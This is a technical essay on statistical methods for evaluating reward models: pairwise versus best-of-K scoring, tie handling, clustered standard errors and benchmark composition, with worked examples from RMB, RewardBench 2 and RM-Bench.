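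| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Strict score | Pairwise accuracy cubed | Normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.9% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 37.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 25.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

The normal curve comes within about 2 points of all three strict scores, while the independence formula is 13 to 15 points too low. The curve is probably too low because it treats all prompts as equally difficult. Strict scores rise faster at high accuracies than at low ones, so a mixture of easy and hard prompts yields a higher strict score than uniform prompts with the same average accuracy. The prompts here are such a mixture, with the Skywork model's pairwise accuracy ranging from 66% on reasoning tasks to 73% on chat and safety.

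Zhou and Li conclude from the gap between the two scores that high pairwise accuracy doesn't necessarily translate into picking the best response. The best strict score of any model was 49.3%, which is poor for a system that has to choose one of four. But arithmetic alone would produce roughly this drop, from 70% to 49%, in any reward model with bell-shaped scores, so the drop isn't evidence of a separate weakness in choosing among several candidates. Evidence of such a weakness would have to be a strict score well below the curve.

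### Forced choice and the common scale

Psychologists worked out the same formula in the 1950s and 1960s. In an m-alternative forced-choice experiment, a listener hears m bursts of noise, one of which also contains a faint tone, and has to say which one contains the tone. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, assumes that each burst produces an impression of varying strength and that the listener picks the strongest. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, the probability of a correct answer is $S_K$ with K = m − 1. The distance between the curves for bursts with and without the tone is called d′ ("d-prime") and corresponds to $d$ in the example above.

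d′ is useful because it puts experiments with different numbers of alternatives on one scale. A listener with a d′ of 1.19 picks correctly 80% of the time from two bursts, 61% from four and 40% from ten, even though their hearing is the same each time. Swets reported in 1959 that forced-choice experiments with different numbers of alternatives yielded similar values of d′ for the same listener and tone.

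Converting leaderboard scores to pairwise accuracy makes them easier to interpret. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2% on the instruction-following items of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25% rather than 50%. Under the normal model, that score corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 62%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.6% on mathematics, which corresponds to just under 90% on pairs. These conversions are rough because rejected responses often aren't interchangeable, as the bursts of noise in a listening experiment are.

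Green also proved, without assuming normal distributions, that accuracy with two alternatives equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of good items that a scorer accepts against the share of bad ones as the acceptance threshold moves. Pairwise accuracy within a prompt is therefore this area, which weights the whole range of thresholds equally. As K grows, the strict score depends increasingly on the end of the curve where the scorer accepts almost no bad items, because the chosen response has to beat the strongest of many rejected responses.

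### When the better reward model depends on K

Two reward models can swap places as the number of rejected responses per prompt changes. Suppose that under model 1, the chosen response outscores exactly 80% of the possible rejected responses to every prompt. Under model 2, it outscores all of them on 75% of prompts and none on the other 25%. Against one rejected response, model 1 leads by 80% to 75%. When the chosen response must outscore every rejected response in a larger set, model 1 trails by 64% to 75% against two, 51% to 75% against three and 13% to 75% against nine.

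Researchers on recommender systems met this problem earlier. They test a system by hiding one item that a user chose, such as a film, and checking how high the system ranks it in the full catalogue. Ranking a whole catalogue takes a lot of computation, so many of them ranked the hidden item against a random sample of other items, often 100. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (2020), showed that for most measures sampling can reverse the order of two systems, even on average over many samples. As the sample shrinks, the measures become more alike, until they all behave like the area under the curve, the one measure that sampling leaves unbiased. Krichene and Rendle advised avoiding sampling where possible and derived corrections for when it is necessary.

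A prompt has unlimited possible bad responses, so a tester cannot compare the good response with all of them. No value of K, the number of bad responses set against the good one, is correct in general, and the tester has to choose it based on how the reward model will be used. A developer who draws 16 responses per prompt, most of them bad, has reason to use a larger K than one who draws four.

A tester can at least see how the result depends on K without collecting more labels. If the chosen response beats $r$ of its K rejected responses, the average result over all smaller items with $k$ of those responses is

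$$\binom{r}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}$$

If a chosen response beats seven of nine rejected ones, its chance of beating every response in a random draw of k from the nine is 78% for k = 1, 42% for k = 3 and 0 for k = 9. Averaging these chances over prompts gives the strict score for every k up to nine from one set of scores. Estimating it for larger k requires an assumption, such as a normal curve.

In practice, the order of reward models may depend on K less than these examples suggest. Pairwise accuracy and the strict score give the same order for the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested, apart from four swaps between neighbours. In the largest swap, one model leads the other by 1.7 points on pairwise accuracy but trails it by 0.7 points on the strict score. Real reward models seem to distribute their errors similarly, at least for K = 3 on items of this kind. The results of an older test look different,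 though only partly because of K.

### The RMB pairs and lists

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, built two sets of comparisons from real users' prompts. Both cover helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rated responses from 14 language models on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. For the pair set, the researchers combined responses to the same prompt with different ratings, kept only pairs less than 2.5 points apart and favoured pairs from different language models. For the list set, they took winners that GPT-4 rated above at least two other responses to the prompt, and put each winner against a list of losers. A reward model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser:

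$$\text{list score}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{K_i} g_{ij}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the reward model scores winner $i$ higher than its loser $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_i$ is the number of losers in list $i$. The chance level of the list score varies with $K_i$. It is one third for a list with two losers and lower for longer lists.

| Model | Type | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, helpfulness | scores single responses | 0.763 | 0.585 |
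| Gemini 1.5 Pro, helpfulness | compares two responses | 0.763 | 0.536 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, harmlessness | scores single responses | 0.663 | 0.497 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, harmlessness | compares two responses | 0.661 | 0.299 |

On helpfulness, InternLM2 and Gemini are tied on pairs but 4.9 points apart on lists, or about 100 of the 2,109 lists. That gap would be roughly three standard errors if the lists were independent, but it is somewhat less because some lists share a prompt. On harmlessness, ArmoRM and Gemini are almost 20 points apart on 1,677 lists, a gap far larger than chance would explain.

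The table is weaker evidence about K than it appears, because the two sets contain different pairs. Only the pair set limits the rating gap, so a list can also contain losers that GPT-4 rated far below the winner. A reward model that judges large differences well and small ones poorly could do relatively well on lists for that reason alone. Separating the effect of K from that of the pairs would require measuring pairwise accuracy within the lists.

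Another likely cause is how the two types of model reach a verdict. A conventional reward model scores the winner once and uses that score in every comparison in the list. Gemini judged two responses at a time, so it could make a new error in each comparison. If a judge errs at random in 5% of comparisons, it loses 5% of the pairs it would otherwise get right but 14% of the lists with three losers. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency across all their models. From pairs to lists, judges that generate text lost an average of 19 points on helpfulness and 22 on harmlessness, while conventional reward models lost 17 and 16. On harmlessness, the judges also sometimes declined to choose because of their own safety rules, and one abstention is enough to fail a list.

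The harmlessness scores of the two Skywork critic models, which generate a verdict on a pair, don't fit this pattern. Each model has the same score for pairs and lists, 0.614 for the larger model and 0.578 for the smaller. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of the critics' potential, but a copying error seems more likely. If the pairs and lists used the same comparisons, the scores would match only if each model got every list either entirely right or entirely wrong. If they used different comparisons, an exact match for both models would be a remarkable coincidence.

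Pairs and lists ranked the models similarly for helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but much less so for harmlessness, at 0.65. List scores also varied more between models, with a standard deviation of 0.121 against 0.076 for pairs on helpfulness, and 0.132 against 0.069 on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that lists distinguish better between models. But a wider spread helps only if it grows by more than the sampling error, and part of the increase is automatic. If scores are normally distributed, two reward models with pairwise accuracies of 70% and 80% have strict scores of 47% and 61% for K = 3, so their 10-point gap becomes 14 points without any new information about either model.

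### Formats since RMB

Later tests mostly use three rejected responses. Malik and colleagues chose this format for RewardBench 2 partly because the lower chance level gives weak models more room to score above chance. On hard items, a pairwise test confines all results to between 50% and 100%.

Other designers start from a full ranking of four responses. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge ideas for research papers. One set has 285 groups of four ideas from recent conference submissions, with one idea each from strongly accepted, accepted, rejected and strongly rejected papers. The paper reports top-1 accuracy, which is the strict score for the best idea against the other three, and pairwise accuracy over all six pairs in each group. The two measures rank the researchers' own reward models differently. The Llama-based version leads on top-1 accuracy by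 42.1% to 41.4%, and the Qwen-based version leads on pairwise accuracy by 67.8% to 65.6%. The top-1 lead amounts to only two groups, so it means little. But the rankings could differ in a larger sample too, because three of the six pairs don't include the best idea.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the format to questions about images and videos. For 240 images, annotators ranked responses from eight models, and the researchers then drew four of the eight at random. For videos, the researchers removed circular preferences and derived rankings from about 94,000 pairwise judgements.

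| Test | Items scored all-or-nothing | Rejected responses per item | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB lists | 3,786 | two or more | at most 33% |
| RewardBench 2, without the ties domain | 1,763 | 3 | 25% |
| RMGAP | 13,164 | 3 | 25% |
| IdeaRewardBench, peer-review groups | 285 | 3 | 25% |
| MR²Bench, images and videos | 735 | 3 | 25% |

The number of items is a poor measure of precision when many items share responses. RMGAP, for example, has 13,164 prompts but only 4,388 responses, because each group of four responses appears with twelve prompts.

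### Tied scores

A conventional reward model gives scores that are real numbers with many digits, so exact ties almost never occur. Ties are common when a language model rates responses in whole numbers, and the rule for handling them can then decide the result.

Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. Several of their judges rate each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, and a response gets a 5 if no number can be read from the output after three attempts. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pairwise accuracy of 30.0% and a strict score of 9.6%, far below the 50% and 25% that random scores would get. The judge probably didn't prefer bad responses. If it scored the bad response higher no more often than the good one, at least 40% of its comparisons were ties. The same problem shows in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had a strict score of 20.0% with ratings from 1 to 10, but 43.8% when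 Zhou and Li asked it whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The two prompts also differ in their criteria, so ties may not explain the whole difference.

Xin and colleagues instead give partial credit for ties. If the best idea is one of $k$ ideas tied for the top score, the item earns $1/k$ of a point, so a tied pair earns half a point. Breaking ties at random would give the same result on average. A judge that gives every response the same rating then scores 25% on groups of four and 50% on pairs. This rule is clearly preferable for judges with coarse ratings, because it keeps the chance score the same for every judge. Counting ties as errors is defensible if the aim is to penalise a judge for failing to separate responses, but then a score below 25% on groups of four no longer means that the judge's order is worse than random.

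### Judges that compare instead of scoring

The strict score formula needs a separate score for each response. A language model that compares responses doesn't produce these scores, so testers have to decide how to present a one-versus-many item to it. Malik and colleagues tested each language model judge both by showing it all four responses and asking for the best, and by having it rate each response separately. They reported the higher of the two results, which gives the judges a slight advantage over conventional reward models, which were scored only one way.

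A third way is to compare the chosen response with each rejected one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, did this on RewardBench 2 with judges that write criteria suited to the two responses and then compare the responses on each criterion. Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so every comparison runs in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict, the result is "same". The chosen response wins the item if it beats all three rejected responses and loses if any of them beats it. Otherwise the item is a tie. This takes six judgements per item, while a conventional reward model computes four scores. With nine rejected responses, it would take 18 judgements, compared with ten scores.

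Judges that compare responses answer "same" often enough for the scoring of ties to matter. On RewardBench 2, the best-scoring judge that Jia and colleagues used, with 235 billion parameters, answered "same" in 10.6% of cases, and one with 8 billion parameters did so in 26.9%. A judge that always answered "same" would score 0% if ties counted as losses and 50% if they earned half a point, although chance is 25%. Half a point is the right credit for a tie between two responses, but a four-way tie should earn a quarter of a point. A published score for such a judge is therefore hard to interpret unless the rule for scoring ties is known.

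The reward model that Yang and colleagues trained falls between the two types. It reads all the candidates in one pass and gives each a score, but every score after the first also depends on the earlier responses. A response's score can therefore change with the other responses and with its place in the list, so the researchers shuffled the order during training to discourage a preference for particular places. In a controlled comparison on a 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 model, this joint scoring picked the best of four responses for 52.5% of images and 47.1% of videos, compared with 41.2% and 37.6% for scoring each response alone with the usual Bradley–Terry training. With a Qwen3-VL model of the same size, joint scoring again led on both best-of-four tests, by 9 and 7 points, but it was 2 to 4 points behind on three of the four pairwise tests. Neither $F(s)^K$ nor the formula for smaller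 items applies to a joint-scoring model, because removing a rejected response may change the scores of those that remain. Measuring its accuracy at each K requires a separate run with lists of that length.

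## More responses per prompt or more prompts

A tester adding 3,000 rejected responses can put them on prompts already in the test or spread them over new ones. Comparisons on the same prompt share its difficulty and often its chosen response, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. The strength of this within-prompt correlation determines how much information each extra response adds.

### What another rejected response adds

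Take $n$ prompts, each with one chosen response and K rejected ones. Let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if the reward model scores the chosen response to prompt $i$ above its $j$-th rejected response, and 0 otherwise. Each $g_{ij}$ has variance $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is pairwise accuracy. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two outcomes on the same prompt. The sum of the K outcomes then has K variance terms of $a(1-a)$ and K(K − 1) covariance terms of $\rho\,a(1-a)$. Dividing by K² gives the variance of one prompt's average, and dividing by $n$ gives the variance of the averaged score:

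$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)=\frac{a(1-a)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

The first factor is the variance for $n$ independent pairs. The second shows that each prompt counts as

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs, its effective number of comparisons. With no correlation this equals K. With perfect correlation it equals 1, and for anything in between it levels off at $1/\rho$ as K grows. Survey statisticians know $1+(K-1)\rho$ as Leslie Kish's design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values of language models, cites it in arguing against treating repeated measurements as independent.

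The correlation follows from a strict score. Two outcomes on a prompt are both 1 only if the chosen response beats two rejected responses at once, which happens with probability $S_2$. Hence

$$\rho=\frac{S_2-a^2}{a(1-a)}$$

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and 80% pairwise accuracy, $S_2$ is 68.7%, so $\rho$ is (0.687 − 0.64)/0.16, or about 0.29. The table applies this value to a tester who wants a 95% margin of 2 points.

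| Rejected responses per prompt | Effective comparisons per prompt | Prompts needed | Responses needed, including chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,540 | 3,070 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 810 | 3,260 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 570 | 5,730 |
| No limit | 3.4 | 450 | – |

Nine rejected responses provide as much information as 2.7 independent pairs, and adding more cannot raise this above about 3.4, because all of them are compared with the same chosen response. If the reward model happens to score that response too low, extra rejected responses only show more precisely how low its score is.

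The best K therefore depends on costs. Suppose a new prompt with its chosen response costs $c$ times as much as one more rejected response. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at

$$K^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With a correlation of 0.29, three rejected responses per prompt are about right if $c$ is 4. Nine are right only if $c$ is about 34. A value that high might apply to a proof that an expert has to write, but it is unlikely to apply to chat prompts from a log.

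The example assumes that all prompts are equally hard. Suppose instead that pairwise accuracy is 95% on half of the prompts and 65% on the other half. The average is still 80%, but comparisons on the same prompt now also share its difficulty, which raises the correlation between their outcomes to 0.40. Nine rejected responses are then worth 2.1 pairs instead of 2.7, and the ceiling falls to 2.5.

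Few papers publish $S_2$, but pairwise accuracy and a strict score on the same items bound it. The best Skywork model on RMGAP scored 70.0% on pairs and 49.2% on the strict score, so its within-prompt correlation must lie between 0.19 and 0.50. For that model, three rejected responses per prompt were therefore worth between 1.5 and 2.2 independent pairs. The normal curve for 70% accuracy gives a correlation of 0.32, well within the range.

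### Several chosen responses and the ROC curve

Pairwise accuracy within a prompt equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Because it is an average over all pairs that can be formed from two groups, it is a U-statistic, a class of estimators whose general theory Hoeffding published in 1948. Medical statisticians have studied the variance of this area for decades because they use the area to judge how well a scan separates sick patients from healthy ones.

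Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that also covers prompts with several chosen responses. With $m$ chosen and K rejected responses, the variance for one prompt is

$$\frac{a(1-a)+(m-1)(Q_1-a^2)+(K-1)(Q_2-a^2)}{mK}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two chosen responses both outscore the same rejected one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one chosen response outscores two rejected ones. $Q_2$ is therefore the same as $S_2$, and setting $m=1$ gives the variance derived above.

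Under the formula, a given number of responses is worth more when split evenly between good and bad. In the normal example, four responses to a prompt are worth 1.9 independent pairs if one is good and three are bad, but 2.5 if two are good and two are bad. With ten responses, the figures are 2.7 for one against nine and 7.4 for five against five. A second good response helps because its score is drawn independently of the first, whereas another bad response is compared with the same good score. Differences in difficulty limit this gain too. If accuracy is 95% on half of the prompts and 65% on the other half, a prompt is worth at most about seven independent pairs, however many good and bad responses it has.

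Hanley and McNeil's example shows that reusing items across comparisons can reduce the number of items needed, but by much less than the number of comparisons suggests. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 with abnormalities and 58 without. Pairing every abnormal image with every normal one gives 2,958 comparisons, but the standard error was about 3 points, the same as for 100 independent pairs. Those 100 pairs would require images from 200 patients, so rating each image once and reusing it across pairs nearly halved the number of patients needed.

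To plan a study before any data exist, Hanley and McNeil suggest calculating $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from exponential distributions:

$$Q_1=\frac{a}{2-a},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2a^2}{1+a}$$

They found that the shape of the distributions barely affects the standard error once the area is known. At 80% accuracy and with equal groups, exponential and normal scores give nearly the same variance, but only because a lower $Q_1$ offsets a higher $Q_2$ in the exponential case. With a single chosen response, $Q_1$ drops out and the shape matters. The within-prompt correlation is 0.44 for exponential scores and 0.29 for normal ones, so the ceiling is 2.25 pairs instead of 3.4. Exponential chosen scores vary four times as much as the rejected ones, so the result depends more on which chosen response is drawn. A tester planning a one-versus-many test should estimate the correlation from a pilot sample rather than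 take it from a formula for medical scans.

DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more*, correlated ROC curves, estimated the variance without assuming any distribution. Their method computes, for each good item, the share of bad items it beats, and for each bad item, the share of good items that beat it. With $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ for the sample variances of these two sets of shares, the estimate is

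$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{s_1^2}{m}+\frac{s_2^2}{K}$$

Computing the same shares for two scorers gives the covariance needed to compare the scorers on the same items. But the method can't estimate the error from a single prompt with one chosen response, because a sample variance requires at least two observations and that prompt's data don't show how a different chosen response would have scored.

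Small groups are a problem even when the formula works. In *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, Cleves (2002) tested the methods of Bamber (1975), Hanley and McNeil, and DeLong and colleagues on 5,000 simulated samples in each of 100 conditions. With continuous scores and at least 25 items per group, all three came close to the true standard error. With ten items per group, they tended to underestimate it when the groups' scores were far apart. On scales with only a few values, Hanley and McNeil's method usually overestimated it. Prompts in reward model tests rarely have even ten responses of each kind.

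Pooling the responses to all prompts into one ROC curve would provide many items, but scores for different prompts don't have a common baseline.

### Standard errors from whole prompts

The practical solution is to measure how much results vary between prompts. A tester computes each prompt's averaged score $\bar g_i$ and treats the $n$ averages as the data:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\bar g_i-\hat a)^2}$$

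This requires no estimate of $\rho$, because the spread of the averages already reflects shared responses and differences in difficulty. To compare two reward models, the tester replaces each average with the difference between the two models' averages on that prompt. McNemar's test on the pooled pairs would be wrong because it treats all discordant pairs as independent.

Pooled accuracy, which gives prompts with more pairs more weight, needs the cluster-robust standard error that Miller recommends for related questions. For $N$ outcomes in total, with $g_{ij}$ as the $j$-th outcome on prompt $i$, it is

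$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (g_{ij}-\hat a)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds up a prompt's deviations before the formula squares the total. The square is large if the deviations all have the same sign and small if they cancel. When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, this formula matches the one for prompt averages, except that one divides by $n$ and the other by $n-1$.

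Miller applied the correction to Anthropic models on ordinary language-model tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The correction was smaller on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, where the error rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

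The same arithmetic limits how much repeated judgements of one item can add. In another of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, unlimited attempts at one question give no more precision than single attempts at three questions.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a variance formula. The tester draws $n$ prompts from the test with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing individual comparisons instead of prompts would split up comparisons that share a prompt and make the interval too narrow. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, but it is useful for scores that combine several conditions, such as the ties measure in RewardBench 2.

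In 1997, Obuchowski extended the method of DeLong and colleagues to grouped data, for studies in which one patient contributes several images. In her simulations, tests that ignored the grouping produced too many false positives, while the corrected tests worked across a wide range of correlations.

Cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian interval built on a model of the groups was reliable. In that model, each group has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution, and the questions in the group are independent given that accuracy. This model suits one-versus-many tests well because randomly drawn rejected responses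 are independent once the prompt and its chosen response are fixed.

The right group is whatever the tester sampled independently, which isn't always the prompt. In RMGAP, each task has twelve prompts that share the same four responses. A strict score near 50% has a margin of 0.9 points if the tester counts prompts and 3.0 points if they count tasks. The true margin lies between the two, and grouping by task would estimate it.

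### Sensitivity of strict and averaged scores

A test to distinguish between reward models needs a score that changes a lot with the model's ability and little with the choice of prompts. The test's sensitivity is the squared slope of the score against ability, divided by the score's variance per prompt. The number of prompts needed to detect a small difference is inversely proportional to this sensitivity.

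In the normal example, ability is the distance $d$ between the mean scores of chosen and rejected responses. The averaged score's expected value is pairwise accuracy for every K, so its slope in $d$ is also the same for every K. The strict score has a steeper slope, but each prompt contributes only a 0 or a 1.

| Score, at 80% pairwise accuracy | Slope against $d$ | Standard deviation per prompt | Sensitivity relative to one pair |
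|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.198 | 0.400 | 1 |
| Averaged, K = 3 | 0.198 | 0.291 | 1.9 |
| Strict, K = 3 | 0.306 | 0.487 | 1.6 |
| Averaged, K = 9 | 0.198 | 0.244 | 2.7 |
| Strict, K = 9 | 0.334 | 0.491 | 1.9 |

With the same responses, a test that uses the strict score needs about 17% more prompts than one that uses the averaged score when each prompt has three rejected responses, and about 41% more when each has nine. The strict score loses information because it treats a chosen response that beats eight of nine rivals the same as one that beats none. This disadvantage shrinks as models improve. With three rejected responses and 70% accuracy, the sensitivity is 1.8 for the averaged score and 1.4 for the strict score. At 90% accuracy, the sensitivities are 2.0 and 1.9, because most failed items contain only one error.

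The reason to use the strict score must therefore be that it measures whether a reward model ranks the best response first. If two reward models differ in how often they do this but have equal pairwise accuracy, the averaged score can't distinguish them, however many prompts are used.

Zhou and colleagues found a wider spread of list scores in RMB, by a factor of 1.6 on helpfulness and 1.9 on harmlessness, but a wider spread is not sensitivity in this sense. Compared with accuracy, for example, Kendall's tau exactly doubles both the spread between models and the standard error.

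On RMB's helpfulness sets, a typical model's standard error is 0.43 points on the 10,067 pairs and 1.08 points on the 2,109 lists, if all items are independent. By this rough comparison, the standard error is 2.5 times as large on the lists, a larger increase than in the spread of the models' scores. But assuming independence understates the standard error on the pairs, because there are almost five pairs per prompt. If the within-prompt correlation were about 0.4, the two formats would separate the models equally well.

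On harmlessness, the noise grows by a factor of 2.2 and there are about seven pairs per prompt, so a correlation of only about 0.1 would be enough to make the lists the better test. They may well be, although some of the extra spread comes from judges that refused to answer. Settling the question would take the item-by-item results rather than the published averages.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the reference

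So far the argument has been about precision. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether more responses per prompt also make a test better at predicting results when the reward model is used. They needed many reward models and a reference ordering without human error, so they built both from the same material.

They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 starting model on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the reference, treating its scores as true quality, and tested the other nine against it, which gave 90 combinations. They also optimised a policy against each of the ten, once by best-of-N sampling with 1,280 responses per prompt and once by reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured how much the policy improved on the reference's scores, as a fraction of the improvement from optimising against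 the reference itself. They then computed the rank correlation between this fraction and the score from each kind of test.

| Test | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Quality of the top-scored response of five | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |

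The ± figures describe the variation over 64 draws of responses to a fixed set of prompts. Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03 but cut the variation by a factor of 2.6, so the main benefit was a more repeatable test. Judging each reward model by the response it ranked first is close to what best-of-N sampling does, but given the variation, it predicted best-of-N results no better than accuracy over all pairs did.

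Five responses in a full reference ordering form ten pairs, which is a much better design than comparing one response against four. If true quality and the reward model's scores follow a joint normal distribution with 80% pairwise accuracy, the standard variance formula for Kendall's tau gives a correlation of only 0.06 between two pairs that share a response. When the reward model overrates a middling response, it is more likely to misrank that response against better ones but less likely to misrank it against worse ones, so the effects partly cancel. The ten pairs therefore give as much precision as 7.2 independent pairs. In the experiment, the variance fell by a factor of about 6.8. This agreement may be partly luck, because the formula is for accuracy and the experiment measured a correlation, but it suggests that most of the gain is ordinary sampling precision.

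That comparison favours five responses per prompt because it keeps the same prompts and so uses more responses in total. Wen and colleagues therefore also fixed the total number of responses, so that more per prompt meant fewer prompts. More responses per prompt was still generally better for both best-of-N and PPO, as the joint normal model predicts. Under that model, a thousand responses are equivalent to 500 independent pairs with two responses per prompt, and to about 1,450 with five per prompt, fully ordered, provided the prompts are equally hard.

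The advantage of more responses per prompt shrank as the total number of responses grew. RewardBench has only 2,733 distinct prompts, which limits a test with two responses per prompt to about 5,500 responses. Beyond that size, Wen and colleagues could test only the designs with more responses per prompt, and the correlation levelled off. Once sampling error is small, the correlation is limited by the part of a policy's quality that accuracy doesn't predict, which neither more prompts nor more responses can reduce. More responses per prompt also helped in a repeat of the experiment with a Qwen 2.5 model as the policy.

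Most real tests are limited by the number of judgements, and ordering five responses takes more judgements than comparing two. To test this case, Wen and colleagues simulated a noisy judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They used a sorting algorithm to order the responses one comparison at a time and held the total number of comparisons fixed. For best-of-N sampling, more responses per prompt still helped, but with a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO, more responses per prompt gave no significant advantage. Their conference slides recommend more responses over more prompts at a fixed budget without mentioning this exception.

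The arithmetic gives reason to expect this fading. Sorting five responses can take seven comparisons even with the most efficient method, and the result is worth about 7.2 independent pairs, while seven comparisons on seven new prompts would be worth seven. For ten responses, the figures are 22 comparisons and about 22 pairs. Sorting therefore saves responses but hardly any comparisons, and any difference in difficulty between prompts makes new prompts the better choice.

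The experiment also understates the value of adding prompts in practice. The comparison of two and five responses used the same prompts in every draw and for judging the policies, so the ± figures don't include error from the choice of prompts. A developer whose users will send different prompts faces that error, and collecting more responses to the old prompts won't reduce it.

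## Choosing the responses to compare

Adding prompts and responses narrows the margin of error around a score, but the score is an average over the pairs the tester chose. If those pairs are easier than the ones the reward model will rank in use, the score will overstate how well it ranks them, however large the sample.

Suppose a comparison set has easy pairs, such as a correct answer against gibberish, and hard pairs, such as a correct answer against one with a single subtle error. Model 1 orders 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard pairs correctly. Model 2 manages 85% and 70%. If a share $w$ of the pairs is easy, the expected accuracy is

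$$a=w\,a_{\text{easy}}+(1-w)\,a_{\text{hard}}$$

| Share of easy pairs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87% | 82% |
| 60% | 79% | 79% |
| 30% | 67% | 74.5% |

If 80% of the pairs in a test set are easy, model 1 will rank first, and adding more pairs of the same kind will make that ranking look more certain. But model 2 would be the better choice for a developer whose policy mostly produces responses that are nearly right.

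Let $a_{\text{test}}$ be the accuracy on the kind of pairs in the test and $a_{\text{use}}$ the accuracy on the kind that occurs in use. With $n$ independent pairs, the average squared error of the measured accuracy $\hat a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat a-a_{\text{use}})^2\big]=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})^2+\frac{a_{\text{test}}(1-a_{\text{test}})}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows, so if the two accuracies differ by 5 points, the typical error never falls below 5 points. At 80% accuracy, 64 pairs of the right kind would give the same typical error as an unlimited number of the wrong kind.

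### Length, formatting and wording

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a comparison set that lets a tester vary the mix of easy and hard pairs. GPT-4o wrote a correct and an incorrect response to each of its roughly 1,300 prompts, except that a model without safety training wrote the bad responses to harmful requests. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists, so each prompt has nine pairs. The chosen response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" pairs, the styles match in the three "normal" pairs, and the rejected response has the more elaborate style in the three "hard" pairs.

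*Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that judges content should do well on all three groups, while one that relies on length or formatting instead does well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

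BTRM and SOLAR have nearly the same average, but BTRM leads by 33 points on easy pairs and trails by 35 on hard ones. The order of Skywork and SOLAR also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. In a set with only these two kinds, Skywork leads if more than 42% of the pairs are easy. Skywork was right on 28.4% of hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below chance.

The published average weights the three groups equally, and *Beyond Rubrics* also reports the average over all nine pairs. Those weights are a convention and don't reflect how often a policy writes long, well-formatted wrong answers. Such answers probably become more common during reinforcement learning, because a reward model that gives higher scores to headings and length pushes the policy towards more elaborate responses, whether right or wrong.

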